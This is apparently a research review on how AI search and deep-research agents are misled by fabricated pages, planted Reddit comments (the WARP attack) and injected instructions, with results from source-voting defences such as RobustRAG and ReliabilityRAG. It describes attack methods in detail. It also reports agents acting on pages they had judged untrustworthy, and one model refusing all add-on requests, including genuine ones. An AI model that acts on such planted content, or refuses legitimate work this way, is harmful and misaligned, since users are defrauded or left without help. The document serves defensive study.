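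Considering who published a claim protects an agent only if it can also verify the publisher's identity. The prestigious institutions in these tests were invented and had little more than a name and a web address. An attacker can also invent one, or post the claim in the comments on a reputable site. Training can make agents depend more on such cues. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes tests that changed only the source labels on evidence. The labels affected the agents' verdicts but not their confidence or how much they searched, and standard reinforcement learning increased the effect in models with 8 billion parameters.

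How readily a model accepts a claim also depends on the claim itself. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of highly plausible claims, but also 82.4% of claims that were impossible by definition or by physical law. They accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics. New products appear all the time, so a model has little basis for rejecting an invented one, as in case B.

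### How many false pages it takes

In most of these tests, a single false page had most of the effect that several did. In Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents, adoption rose only from 54.7% with one document to 58.3% with five. Yu and colleagues varied how many of ten search results were fabricated and asked Qwen3-8B to judge the claim. It accepted the claim 88.1% of the time with one fabricated result and at least 98.0% with five or more. This result comes from one small model, and the honest results didn't mention the invented thing, so the model had no contrary evidence to weigh. But case B is similar, because honest reviewers have never heard of the attacker's product.

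Extra pages repeating a false claim do more harm when they push the correct source out of the search results. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave search agents questions whose answers appeared in a particular Wikipedia passage, then added reworded copies of a false answer to the collection. With one copy, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 41.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and with eight copies it switched on 58.8%. The agents saw only three results per search, so the copies filled the list and the agents stopped searching sooner. In three agents built on this model, 53% to 72% of runs reached the original passage with one copy, but only 20% to 31% did with eight.

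These agents were better at weighing evidence than at finding it. When they reached the original passage, eight copies misled them no more often than one, and they adopted the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when they never saw the passage.

Longer lists of search results don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two models received a wrong hint and then searched with either five or twenty results per query. The longer lists raised the share of relevant pages in the results by 8.6 percentage points. But the models opened those pages no more often, and their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

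### Recognising a false page and using it anyway

Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five different models, each able to search, had all judged it misleading. Three of those models later ran the research agents. These three had identified every one of the documents as false when asked directly, but they often adopted the documents' conclusions while writing a report.

This suggests that developers could gain a lot just by getting agents to use judgement they already have. However, the direct check was easier than the research task. In the check, the model had only one document to assess and searched a web that didn't contain the false documents, whereas during the research, the agent had a long report to write and its search results included them. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

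*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how credible models rated a claim with whether they acted on it in the same conversation. Five models each read 196 false notices, for example about payments or schedules, and rated their credibility on a seven-point scale. The user then asked the model to act on the notice using simulated tools. When a model had rated a notice at three or below, it still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The user's request probably explains some of this, since harmful actions became less common when the researchers removed it. Even so, an agent may act on a page it has just called untrustworthy.

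Asking the agent to rate the page helped somewhat, since harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average without that step. A developer could go further and have software block any purchase that relies on a page the agent has rated poorly, but this would help only when the agent rates the page correctly.

### Verification prompts and checking agents

Zhu and colleagues tried two ways to make DeerFlow verify claims. In one, they added a prompt to the user's request instructing the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, and to base its conclusions only on primary sources or on reliable sources that don't just repeat each other. The agent had to qualify or leave out any claim with weaker support.

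The other was a checking agent that used the same model and worked on the finished report. It listed the claims that mattered to the conclusion and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims it found support for, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
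| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped with every model, and the best result, 15%, is a large improvement. But with Intern-S1-Pro, combining them gave a rate of 62%, worse than the prompt alone (57%) or the checker alone (58%). The researchers attribute this to the checker searching the same contaminated pool as the original agent, where it could find the false document again and count it as support for the claim.

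A checker that searches the open web has the same problem, because it can still find the attacker's page. A developer could stop the checker from counting the page that made the claim as evidence, or give it a list of trusted references. Trusted references worked in Zscaler's test of a fake cryptocurrency site, and the antivirus agent could use a list of established testing laboratories. But a deep-research agent covers too many subjects for anyone to prepare references for them all.

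Prompts did much less in tests on smaller models. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance of invented claims from 84.4% to 79.7%. A defensive prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B no protection against Yang and colleagues' copied answers. Specific corrections worked better than general advice. Acceptance in Yu and colleagues' experiment fell to 57.1% when they added articles refuting the claim, and to 27.8% when they sent a correction to every agent. Such corrections require someone to already know that the claim is false.

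Greater suspicion can also make an agent carry out fewer legitimate requests. A simple warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models Kanaan and colleagues tested. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. Similarly, an antivirus agent can't do its job if it distrusts every review. Zhu and colleagues counted only false conclusions when testing defences, so their results don't show how many true findings the prompt and the checker removed.

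### Training agents to find the original source

Standard training can discourage search agents from researching carefully. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on questions that always have an answer, and reward them only for getting it right. Yang and colleagues point out that a wrong guess is then penalized no more than admitting ignorance, and that the agent does well by stopping at the first page that gives an answer.

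In the first stage of their alternative, a larger model produces example searches using hints about which articles to consult, and the agent learns from the runs that went beyond the copies and found the original passage. In the second stage, the agent trains by reinforcement learning with a different reward. It scores 1 point for a correct answer if it has retrieved the original passage, or for declining to answer when the researchers have removed the evidence. A correct answer without the original passage scores 0.25, declining an answerable question scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving relevant passages, whatever it answers.

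Suppose the agent has retrieved the original passage and its answer is correct with probability p. Leaving aside the bonus, which is the same either way, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)λ.

Answering scores better on average than declining, which earns zero points, only if p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, as in standard training, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which makes answering worthwhile above a probability of about 9%. An agent that spends money should be more cautious. A threshold of 90% would need λ = 9.

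The training reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-7B abandoned for a false one from 41.9% to 14.3% with one copy, and from 58.8% to 28.9% with eight. This is good evidence that training can improve how an agent handles conflicting sources. However, the model's accuracy with eight copies rose only from 5.5% to 16.7%, so it still failed on five out of six questions. The tests also used small models and a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia in which every question had a known original source.

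In case B there is no original source, because the laboratory never tested the product. The agent has to notice that the evidence is missing, and training models to do this has had mixed results. When the researchers removed the evidence, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 49.2% of the time before training and 37.6% after. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 5.0% to 52.5%.

An agent trained on fabricated pages could also learn to recognise their format without learning anything about sources. In an example from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of the planted documents with no false alarms. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same text for true and false copies and changing only the answer. In *MetaResearcher*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026)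 propose training deep-research agents on false articles like Shah and Ozgur's, but they have only planned the experiments so far.

### When the confirmation is also false

In all of these methods, the agent looks for confirmation, which an attacker can also supply. For case B, the attacker could build a website for an invented laboratory, publish the test result there and add a few favourable reviews elsewhere. An agent that looked up the laboratory would then find apparent confirmation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep-research agents treated reworded copies of one false claim as independent support.

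A human researcher might ask how long the laboratory has existed, who else cites it, and whether its reviews share the same phrases. An agent can ask these questions too, but the answers also come from web pages. Checking still makes the attack harder, because one false page is no longer enough. How much harder depends on whether the agent can tell that several pages have the same author.

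## Capping the weight of any one source in the result

An agent can limit the effect of a false page without detecting that it is false. Suppose the antivirus agent reads its ten review pages separately and records which product each one favours, and ordinary software then picks the product with the most votes. The attacker's page supplies only one vote out of ten, whether it lies about a laboratory test, as in case B, or instructs the agent to name a particular product. The instruction can't change the other votes because the model that reads it sees no other page and decides only that page's vote.

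A cap on each source's weight applies however convincing the page is. When an agent reads all its sources together, one of them can outweigh the rest. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), for example, agents adopted corrupted search results 68.0% of the time on average. If the sources voted on the result instead, even the reworded injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests would get only one vote each.

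The model that reads the pages must not have tools, because otherwise an instruction like the one in case A could take effect before any vote. Like CaMeL and masking, this approach therefore needs a quarantined model, and it adds a rule for combining that model's answers.

### How large a lead is safe

Let the leading product have a votes and the runner-up b. An attacker who takes over one page that voted for the leader can switch its vote to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. With k pages it shrinks by at most 2k, and the winner can't change if

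a − b > 2k.

If the ten pages split 7 to 3, the lead is 4. One page can reduce the lead by at most 2, making the vote 6 to 4, so no single page can change the result. Two bad pages could produce a 5–5 tie, so the guarantee covers only one. If the vote is 5 to 4, with one page naming no product, a single switched vote makes it 4 to 5 and the other product wins.

Reviewers seldom split between just two products. If the votes fall 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the lead is 1 and a single page could change which established product wins. But the product in case B is invented, so no honest page votes for it and b is 0. The leader then wins if a > 2k, so three votes are enough to keep out a fake that one page promotes.

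The vote guarantees that up to k bad pages won't change the result. The result will still be wrong if seven honest reviewers share a mistake. Someone also has to choose k, which can't be determined from the vote itself.

### How RobustRAG combines answers

The method comes from Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching passages relevant to a question and giving them to a language model to answer from. Votes are easy to count if the question is multiple-choice, but "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways to combine free text. One counts keywords:

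1. Software divides the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap. By default, each passage is a group of its own.
2. A language model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. An answer that repeats a keyword still adds only one to its count.
4. Software discards the keywords whose counts fall below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

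In the tests with short answers, the threshold was a fifth of the number of answers, up to a maximum of three. With ten answers, a keyword needs a count of two, so a product name that comes only from the attacker's page never reaches the final step. With five answers, the threshold falls to one and the name does reach that step. The cap is therefore weakest on subjects that few pages cover.

The other way works while the model is writing. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next one. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, adds them up, and picks the token with the highest total. It adds that token to the answer and repeats. A probability can't exceed 1, so an injected passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For longer texts, if the top two totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would choose without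 any passage.

### What the certificate guarantees

A RobustRAG certificate gives a minimum quality for the answer to one question. The minimum holds no matter what a stated number of injected passages contain, even if the attacker knows the whole system. To compute it for the keyword method, software sorts the keywords into those that will always survive filtering, those that never can, and those the attacker can keep or remove. The model then answers from the first group plus each possible combination of the third, and the worst answer sets the minimum. If there are too many combinations to try, the procedure reports no guarantee.

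Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three sets. Each question came with ten passages from Google Search, one of them corrupted. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is provably correct whatever that one passage contains. The ranges cover two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and both ways of combining free text.

| Questions | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy |
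|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The guarantee covers most of the multiple-choice questions that the system answers correctly, but only about half of the short-answer ones. Attacks on the remaining questions may still fail, but there is no proof that they will. In tests, attacks using injected instructions or false claims succeeded at most 15% of the time on short answers, compared with 37% to 97% against ordinary RAG. The attacks changed accuracy by no more than about six points.

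The models are old, but the bound on a page's weight doesn't depend on how well a model resists attack. A better model would probably raise the certified figures, since it would answer correctly more often from the non-malicious pages.

However, developers can compute the certificate only in testing, because it requires clean passages and the correct answer, and an agent in use has neither. A developer can still check the lead in a live vote and have the agent stop or ask the user when the lead is too small.

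Putting more passages in each group improves RobustRAG's separate answers but reduces the number of votes. One configuration lost 7 points of accuracy without an attack, and putting three passages in each group removed the loss. Ten passages then make only four groups, so one bad passage controls a quarter of the votes. If all ten are in one group, RobustRAG becomes ordinary RAG. Its guarantees weaken as the number of bad passages rises, and they disappear when half are bad. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer a question.

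### ReliabilityRAG

Reducing each page to keywords loses a lot of information, which matters for a research report. To avoid this loss, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which pages to trust. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. Software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers contain no contradictions, and the main model reads those pages in full. If several sets tie for largest, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

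For example, if seven review pages favour one antivirus program and three favour others, the seven form the largest consistent set, and only they reach the main model. This excludes the attacker's page, which is one of the three, but it also excludes the other two, which may be honest reviews by people who prefer a different product.

With a perfect contradiction detector, this method would select exactly the honest pages whenever they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect detector, the chance of selecting a bad page falls exponentially as the number of pages grows, provided an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the detector's error rates are low enough. They report better robustness than earlier methods, high accuracy without an attack, and good results on long answers, where those methods did poorly.

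The conditions are fairly demanding. With eight honest pages and two bad ones, the detector's rate of falsely reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must stay below about 6%, and this limit falls as the number of honest pages rises. The chosen detector gets about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately hard one wrong, although these figures include other kinds of mistake. Honest product reviews also contradict one another quite often, which violates the proof's assumption even when the detector is correct.

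The selection step doesn't cap a page's weight the way RobustRAG does. A bad page that passes selection enters the main model's context in full, including any instructions. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack must make a page's answer differ from those from legitimate pages, or it would achieve nothing. That seems right if the user wants one answer, but it is less clear for a list of recommendations, where a page can add an invented product without contradicting the other pages.

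Researchers also disagree about whether to use search rank. Shen and colleagues point out that search engines have spent more than two decades making it hard for a manipulative page to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. An attacker may not need to promote a new page if the public can edit one that already ranks highly.

### PRA-RAG

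*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the model doesn't have to write a separate answer for every page. It forms every possible group of, say, three pages out of eight, and looks for the group whose combined embedding lies closest to more than half of all the groups. It then averages the embeddings of those three pages, giving more weight to pages closer to the question, and the model answers from that average.

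The method needs most groups to be free of bad pages. Eight pages make 56 groups of three. One bad page leaves 35 clean groups, which is a majority, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers only one bad page in eight. The experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 pages in eight.

This table compares PRA-RAG with the keyword version of RobustRAG, in Tan and colleagues' own tests against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages.

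| Model and question set | RobustRAG: accuracy | RobustRAG: attack success | PRA-RAG: accuracy | PRA-RAG: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 66% | 9% | 62% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, MS-MARCO | 66% | 12% | 63% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 56% | 24% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 40% | 8% | 49% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, MS-MARCO | 40% | 7% | 68% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 31% | 10% | 49% | 0% |

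PRA-RAG let through fewer attacks than RobustRAG in every case and answered in about 6 seconds, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG was more accurate with Vicuna but less accurate with Mistral, so the paper's claim of consistently better performance holds for attack success but not for accuracy.

The certificates also cover different things. RobustRAG's applies to the answer, while PRA-RAG's limits how far bad pages can turn the averaged embedding from its original direction. Under attack, this limit averaged between 0.84 and 2.34 radians (roughly 48 to 134 degrees), depending on the test. A limit above 90 degrees allows the embedding to end up with no similarity to the original. The certificate therefore doesn't prove the low attack rates, which are experimental results. Tan and colleagues also designed PRA-RAG to resist false passages rather than injected instructions.

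### From answers to payments

All three systems produce text, whereas an agent's action has several parts. A payment needs a payee, an amount and an account, and the evidence for each may come from different places. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, extend the cap to actions of this sort. Their software reads each source separately and lets the action run only if every part passes a check:

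- For the payee's identity, a required set of independent sources must be present, and all of them must agree.
- For other values that several independent sources report, a value passes if no more than k sources disagree with it and no other value meets the same condition.
- The amount must fall within what the user or company authorised.
- The account number usually comes from one source, so it must match both the payee's name at the bank and a list of approved accounts.

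Before reading anything untrusted, the software also fixes the type of action, the transaction and the sources that may provide evidence. A malicious page therefore can't redirect the agent to a different transaction whose details are all valid.

Pandey and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. Suppose at most one source is corrupt. If two independent sources agree, their value must be correct, because at least one of them is honest. But the attacker can make them disagree, and the software must then stop and ask a person. With three independent sources that would all agree without an attack, a rule that requires only two matching values still accepts the correct value after the attacker changes one source. If up to k sources may be corrupt, this second level needs more than 2k independent sources, which is the same as the voting condition when all honest sources agree.

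For a single fact, no safe rule can accept a value more often than the rule that allows up to k dissenters, where k is the number of sources that might be corrupt. When that rule accepts no value, either two different values or none are consistent with the evidence and k corrupt sources, so any choice could be wrong. The proof assumes that honest sources all report the same true value, which suits the name of a payee but not the choice of an antivirus program. With a 7–3 vote and k = 1, this rule blocks the purchase, since one corrupt source can't account for three dissenters. A plain vote would allow it, because one page couldn't have changed the winner.

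A realistic injection fooled four of the five current models tested, and an agent without the check then carried out the fraudulent action in most attacks. With the check, no unsafe action went through. The attacks weren't optimised against the defence, so the proof is better evidence than these results. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody can forge a source's identity and that the model reads the honest sources correctly. One model reads all the sources, so a systematic reading error could corrupt every vote at once.

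The rule also works only if independent sources exist. Pandey and colleagues counted them for 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, where several governments and international bodies often publish the same kind of fact. About 15% had three or more independent issuers, and roughly three-quarters had only one. None of 450 packages from npm, a public library of software components, had three independent records of where its code came from. These counts are upper estimates, so independent sources are probably even rarer.

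### Public comment pages that many questions share

Reading many pages may not protect a deep-research agent from relying too heavily on one source. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how varied those pages are by giving 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, to three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were on sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit.

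In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system also retrieved some public page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. Among commercial products, public pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in reports by OpenAI's Deep Research. Neither figure counts pages the products read but didn't cite.

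For each topic and system, the researchers then chose the public page that recurred most often and simulated an edit to it. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, so nothing false appeared on the real web. The attack, called WARP, had no effect unless the agent's own searches found the page.

| Outcome with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
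|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs in which the agent received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

When the agent received the altered text, 38–51% of reports named the invented item. The paper's abstract mislabels this range, which comes from the bottom row of the results table, as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the item and 34–61% cited the attacker's text.

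When the agent received the text, reports on the antivirus questions named the invented product in 50% of Co-STORM runs, 60% of STORM runs and 20% of OmniThink runs. There were about 16 questions per topic, so these rates are rough. The systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a newer one might be harder to fool. But how often the same pages recur depends largely on the search engine and the topic, so a better model wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

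Surrounding the added text with more text gave only limited protection. When the systems read whole Reddit threads and the researchers added about 130 words at the end of up to three of them, the added text made up less than 4% of what the agent read. The invented item still appeared in reports in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the agent received it.

People may already be trying this. After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said they had found similar planted posts. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from such forums, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

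### Three defences against planted comments

Zhang and colleagues tried defences at three points: blocking public sites, screening what the agent reads, and checking the finished report. They conclude that none stops the attack without making reports worse, but the evidence differs between the three.

Blocking eight large public sites stops attacks through those sites, but not through smaller forums or hostile websites. The block cut the pages that Co-STORM retrieved from 12.5 to 10.2 per question and its citations from 14.9 to 12.9. The average quality score, given by a language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the score doesn't reflect the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible, but their measurements don't show a serious loss of quality. A developer who cares most about preventing manipulation could reasonably accept these reductions.

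Having a model screen each public page would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33–61%, but the paper gives no detection rate for either. The researchers also tested three detectors that need less computation, which look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. They scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would discard the honest posts and keep the planted ones.

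Checking the finished report worked no better. Reports with the invented item resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another. The attack changes only a sentence or two, so it has little effect on a general comparison.

None of these defences caps the weight of a source, though a cap seems a natural response to WARP. If one Reddit thread names an invented antivirus program and nine other pages don't, RobustRAG's keyword threshold would remove the program's name. An attacker could respond by altering more pages. With three altered pages, the share of all reports that named the invented item rose to between 33% and 46%. A threshold of two would not stop three altered pages. A threshold of four would, but it would also remove any true finding that fewer than four pages report.

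### Counting independent sources

Voting across sources limits an attacker only if the attacker controls few votes, and giving each web page one vote doesn't guarantee that. A Reddit thread has many authors, but a single comment may determine how a model interprets the whole thread. One person can also comment on ten threads under different names. Software can count all of Reddit as one source, but then hundreds of honest users share one vote, and an attacker may control it with a single comment.

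Copying causes a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose seven of the ten review pages favour the same antivirus program, but four of them copied their ranking from one magazine article. Anyone who can change that article can change four votes and turn 7 to 3 into 3 to 7. Replacing 2k with twice the number of votes that k corruptions can change keeps the rule valid. Here one corruption can change four votes, so the lead would have to exceed 8.

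Pandey and colleagues deal with copies by counting the fewest parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all support for a fact, which mathematicians call a minimum hitting set. For the seven reviews, those parties are the magazine and the three remaining reviewers, so seven pages count as four sources. The vote is then 4 to 3 and no longer safe against one bad source. In their data, a national sanctions list that republishes a United Nations listing adds no independent support, and two records of where a software package came from count as one if both depend on GitHub.

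Applying this to the web requires knowing who copied whom. An authority that republishes a sanctions list often says so, but a review site that rewrites another's ranking usually doesn't. Pandey and colleagues could only estimate an upper limit even in their two well-documented fields, because exact records of dependence don't exist. Software could look for shared wording, owners or links, but a language model can rewrite one review in ten styles at almost no cost. The number of independent sources on the open web is therefore an estimate, and the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

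### Facts that no single page contains

Reading pages separately also prevents the agent from combining facts from different pages. If the user wants the best-scoring antivirus program under $60, one page may have the test scores and another the prices. Neither page answers the question alone, so a model that reads them separately should reply each time that it doesn't know. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and applying RobustRAG to each.

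That would work for the antivirus example, but each part would need enough pages of its own and must be answered correctly. If each of the two parts independently had a 71% chance of getting a certified answer, both would get one only about half the time. A research report may depend on dozens of such steps. It may also need an argument connecting them that no page states, so voting can't produce it.

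Some facts have only one proper source, such as a laboratory's page for the list of products it tested or a shop's page for its price. Ten reviewers who repeat the laboratory's result add little evidence, and if they misquote it, they outvote the laboratory. Pandey and colleagues prove that when a fact has only one source, and that source may be corrupt, no rule can make it safe to act on that fact without trusted outside confirmation. A cap can then only discard the page or let it through. Deciding whether a sole source deserves full weight requires a judgement separate from the vote.

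### Pages that change what the agent reads next

The voting guarantee assumes that the other nine pages stay the same whatever the attacker's page contains. That holds when software fetches ten pages at once and then stops. But an agent that reads a page at step 3 may base its next search on it. If the page mentions an invented laboratory and the agent searches for that name, the attacker may have written most of the results. The vote would then count several of the attacker's pages, even though the agent started with only one.

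Some research systems also carry material forward past any later vote. Co-STORM keeps a store of findings while it works. Zhang and colleagues found that planted text only has to be cited in one turn to stay in that store and reach the final report, and a cap on the last step doesn't undo this.

A developer can restore the guarantee by fixing the list of searches before the agent reads anything, as plan-then-execute designs do. Another option is to let the agent run a new search only if several independent pages point to it. Both methods restrict the agent most when it depends on a single page. The context-dependent tasks in AgentPI, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, include following a configuration file and choosing between two actions based on a result. In tasks like these, one file or result may properly determine the next step, and requiring several sources to agree would stop the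 agent from doing what the user asked.

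## Whether injected instructions and misleading content are one problem

Many of the defences that stop case A do little against case B. Developers need separate defences against instructions and falsehoods unless the two are one problem, in which case a single limit might cover both. OpenAI argues for a shared limit, while researchers whose designs separate planning from reading mostly treat the problems as distinct.

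### OpenAI's case for one problem

OpenAI reports that filters on incoming text, which security teams often recommend, usually miss fully developed attacks. The email about a company restructuring, for example, mentioned a meeting the previous Thursday, presented its requests as routine personnel work, and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to carry them out. None of this is unusual in an office email, so a filter could not recognise the attack without information about whether the meeting took place and whether anyone had authorised the assistant.

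Filters often lack that information, so OpenAI concludes that detecting such an injection is as hard as detecting a lie. Its remedy is to limit what a deceived agent can do, which works the same way whether an order or a false statement deceived it.

This is a good argument against relying on filters, but an agent doesn't always need to know whether a claim is true. Software could apply a rule that emails can't grant permissions. It would only need to know where the text came from, and the claim about authorisation would have no effect even if it were true. No such rule works for the claim that an antivirus program won a laboratory test, because the agent has to accept some claims of that kind to do its job. Software can therefore use a text's origin to decide whether it has authority over the agent, but not whether it is true.

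### The case for two problems

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, calls the distinction between injected instructions and misleading content fundamental. The title is his term for misleading content. He compares two websites that sell airline tickets for £100. One contains an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket should disregard the instruction whatever the facts are. The refund would reduce the price to £10, so the agent should accept the offer if it is genuine, but it can't tell from the wording whether it is.

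Schlichtkrull then gave 19 models 60 misleading documents and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. Without protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. With a fact-check of the document, they passed on 3.3% to 76.7%, and with a warning about the source, 0% to 50%. With both, no model passed on more than 31.7%. The source warning helped every model more than the fact-check did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results show that an agent can resist misleading content much better when it has evidence from outside the page.

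Nikolić and colleagues distinguish attacks on the control flow, which masking blocks by design, from attacks on the data flow. They call data-flow attacks a known limitation of designs like theirs, which others handle with rules about actions and requests for confirmation.

They argue that a single false value usually makes the agent less useful without breaching security, unless the agent is choosing which item to act on. When the agent combines many reviews, the quarantined model reads each one in a fresh context, so an instruction in one review can change only the answer about that review. An attacker would need to control a substantial share of the reviews to reliably change the overall verdict.

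This division is useful because a designer can check which text reaches the planner but can't check every claim on the web. Garby and colleagues argue, however, that tracking where information flows can replace a fixed split between two models. They prove that, for any program in their language, untrusted input can't affect the probabilities of trusted results, apart from whether the program finishes. This holds whether the input contains instructions or false claims.

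However, an agent that chooses a product from reviews has to let untrusted text affect a purchase. In Garby and colleagues' language, the program does this with an explicit step called endorsement, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. The proof shows that endorsing a value leaves the protection of secrets intact, so an agent that endorsed the name of the invented antivirus program still couldn't leak the card number. But the proof doesn't establish that the value is true. One mechanism can thus cover both problems until the agent has to rely on a claim it has read.

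### A false product recall

In case A, an instruction leads to an action the user never requested, and in case B, a lie leads to a poor choice within the requested task. Other combinations are possible, such as a lie that leads to an unrequested action. Suppose a user has ordered a smoke alarm and asks an agent how to install it. A web page falsely says that the manufacturer has recalled that model, so the agent cancels the order and buys another brand.

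The page contained false information but no instructions. It still changed the agent's control flow by causing it to add a cancellation and a purchase. The distinction between instructions and falsehoods therefore doesn't match the distinction between control flow and data flow.

Filters and training against injected instructions have nothing to detect in this case. A plan fixed in advance with no cancellation step would prevent the harm, but if the plan had a branch for recalled products, one false answer would be enough to trigger it. Requiring the user's approval should work better here than in the antivirus purchase, because the user can look up the recall on the manufacturer's website. The agent could also check there itself. Voting among sources is less suitable, since a genuine recall may first appear on a single page and the user needs to know about it quickly.

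### Installation steps the user wants followed

A user who asks an agent to install a program from its documentation has authorized the agent to follow the page's instructions. In Zscaler's test, fake documentation added a payment to this kind of task and led four of 26 models to buy a licence key. The payment is unauthorized if the user agreed only to an installation, and the page is also misleading if it presents an unnecessary payment as required.

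A trained model or filter therefore has to judge each step separately. A planner that never sees the documentation can't use the unfamiliar steps in it. Limiting what the agent can do works best. An isolated test machine with no payment card or private files would let the agent follow most installation steps while limiting the damage from a bad one.

False information can also determine whose instructions the agent follows. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In each of ten scenarios, three fabricated search results promoted the same nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the exact command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were genuine.

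### What a page's author is entitled to decide

If some instructions are legitimate, developers need another way to recognise an attack. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) propose asking what the author of a text is entitled to claim or decide. They distinguish participants, whose content the task needs, from bystanders, whose content the agent merely comes across. Bystanders have no legitimate role in the task, so any attempt they make to redirect the agent counts as an injection. A participant's attempt counts only if it exceeds the participant's authority.

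For example, the rule allows a job applicant to claim in a CV to be a security expert, but not to tell the recruiter's agent to hire them or to state that the personnel department has approved the hire. The rule treats the false statement about approval as an injection even though it contains no instruction. Similarly, a supplier may change the amount on its own invoice, but an unrelated email that leads the agent to pay a different amount is an attack.

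This rule fits the installation case well, because a software publisher may explain how to install its program but may not decide what the user spends. It can also apply to case B, where a reviewer may describe their own experience of an antivirus program, but only the laboratory can say which program won its test. But the rule doesn't cover every harmful lie. An applicant who invents their expertise stays within their authority, and the lie may still lead the recruiter to hire the wrong person.

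Wang, Xiang and their co-authors used the rule to add attacks to three existing agent benchmarks, covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. They tested MELON, CaMeL, Meta SecAlign and another defence called DRIFT. None was consistently strong in both security and usefulness.

### A true but selective review

A review of an antivirus program might accurately report its high detection rate and low price but omit that it makes computers very slow. The review contains no instructions or false statements. Schlichtkrull still counts omission and bias as attacks by content, because they can mislead an agent as effectively as a lie.

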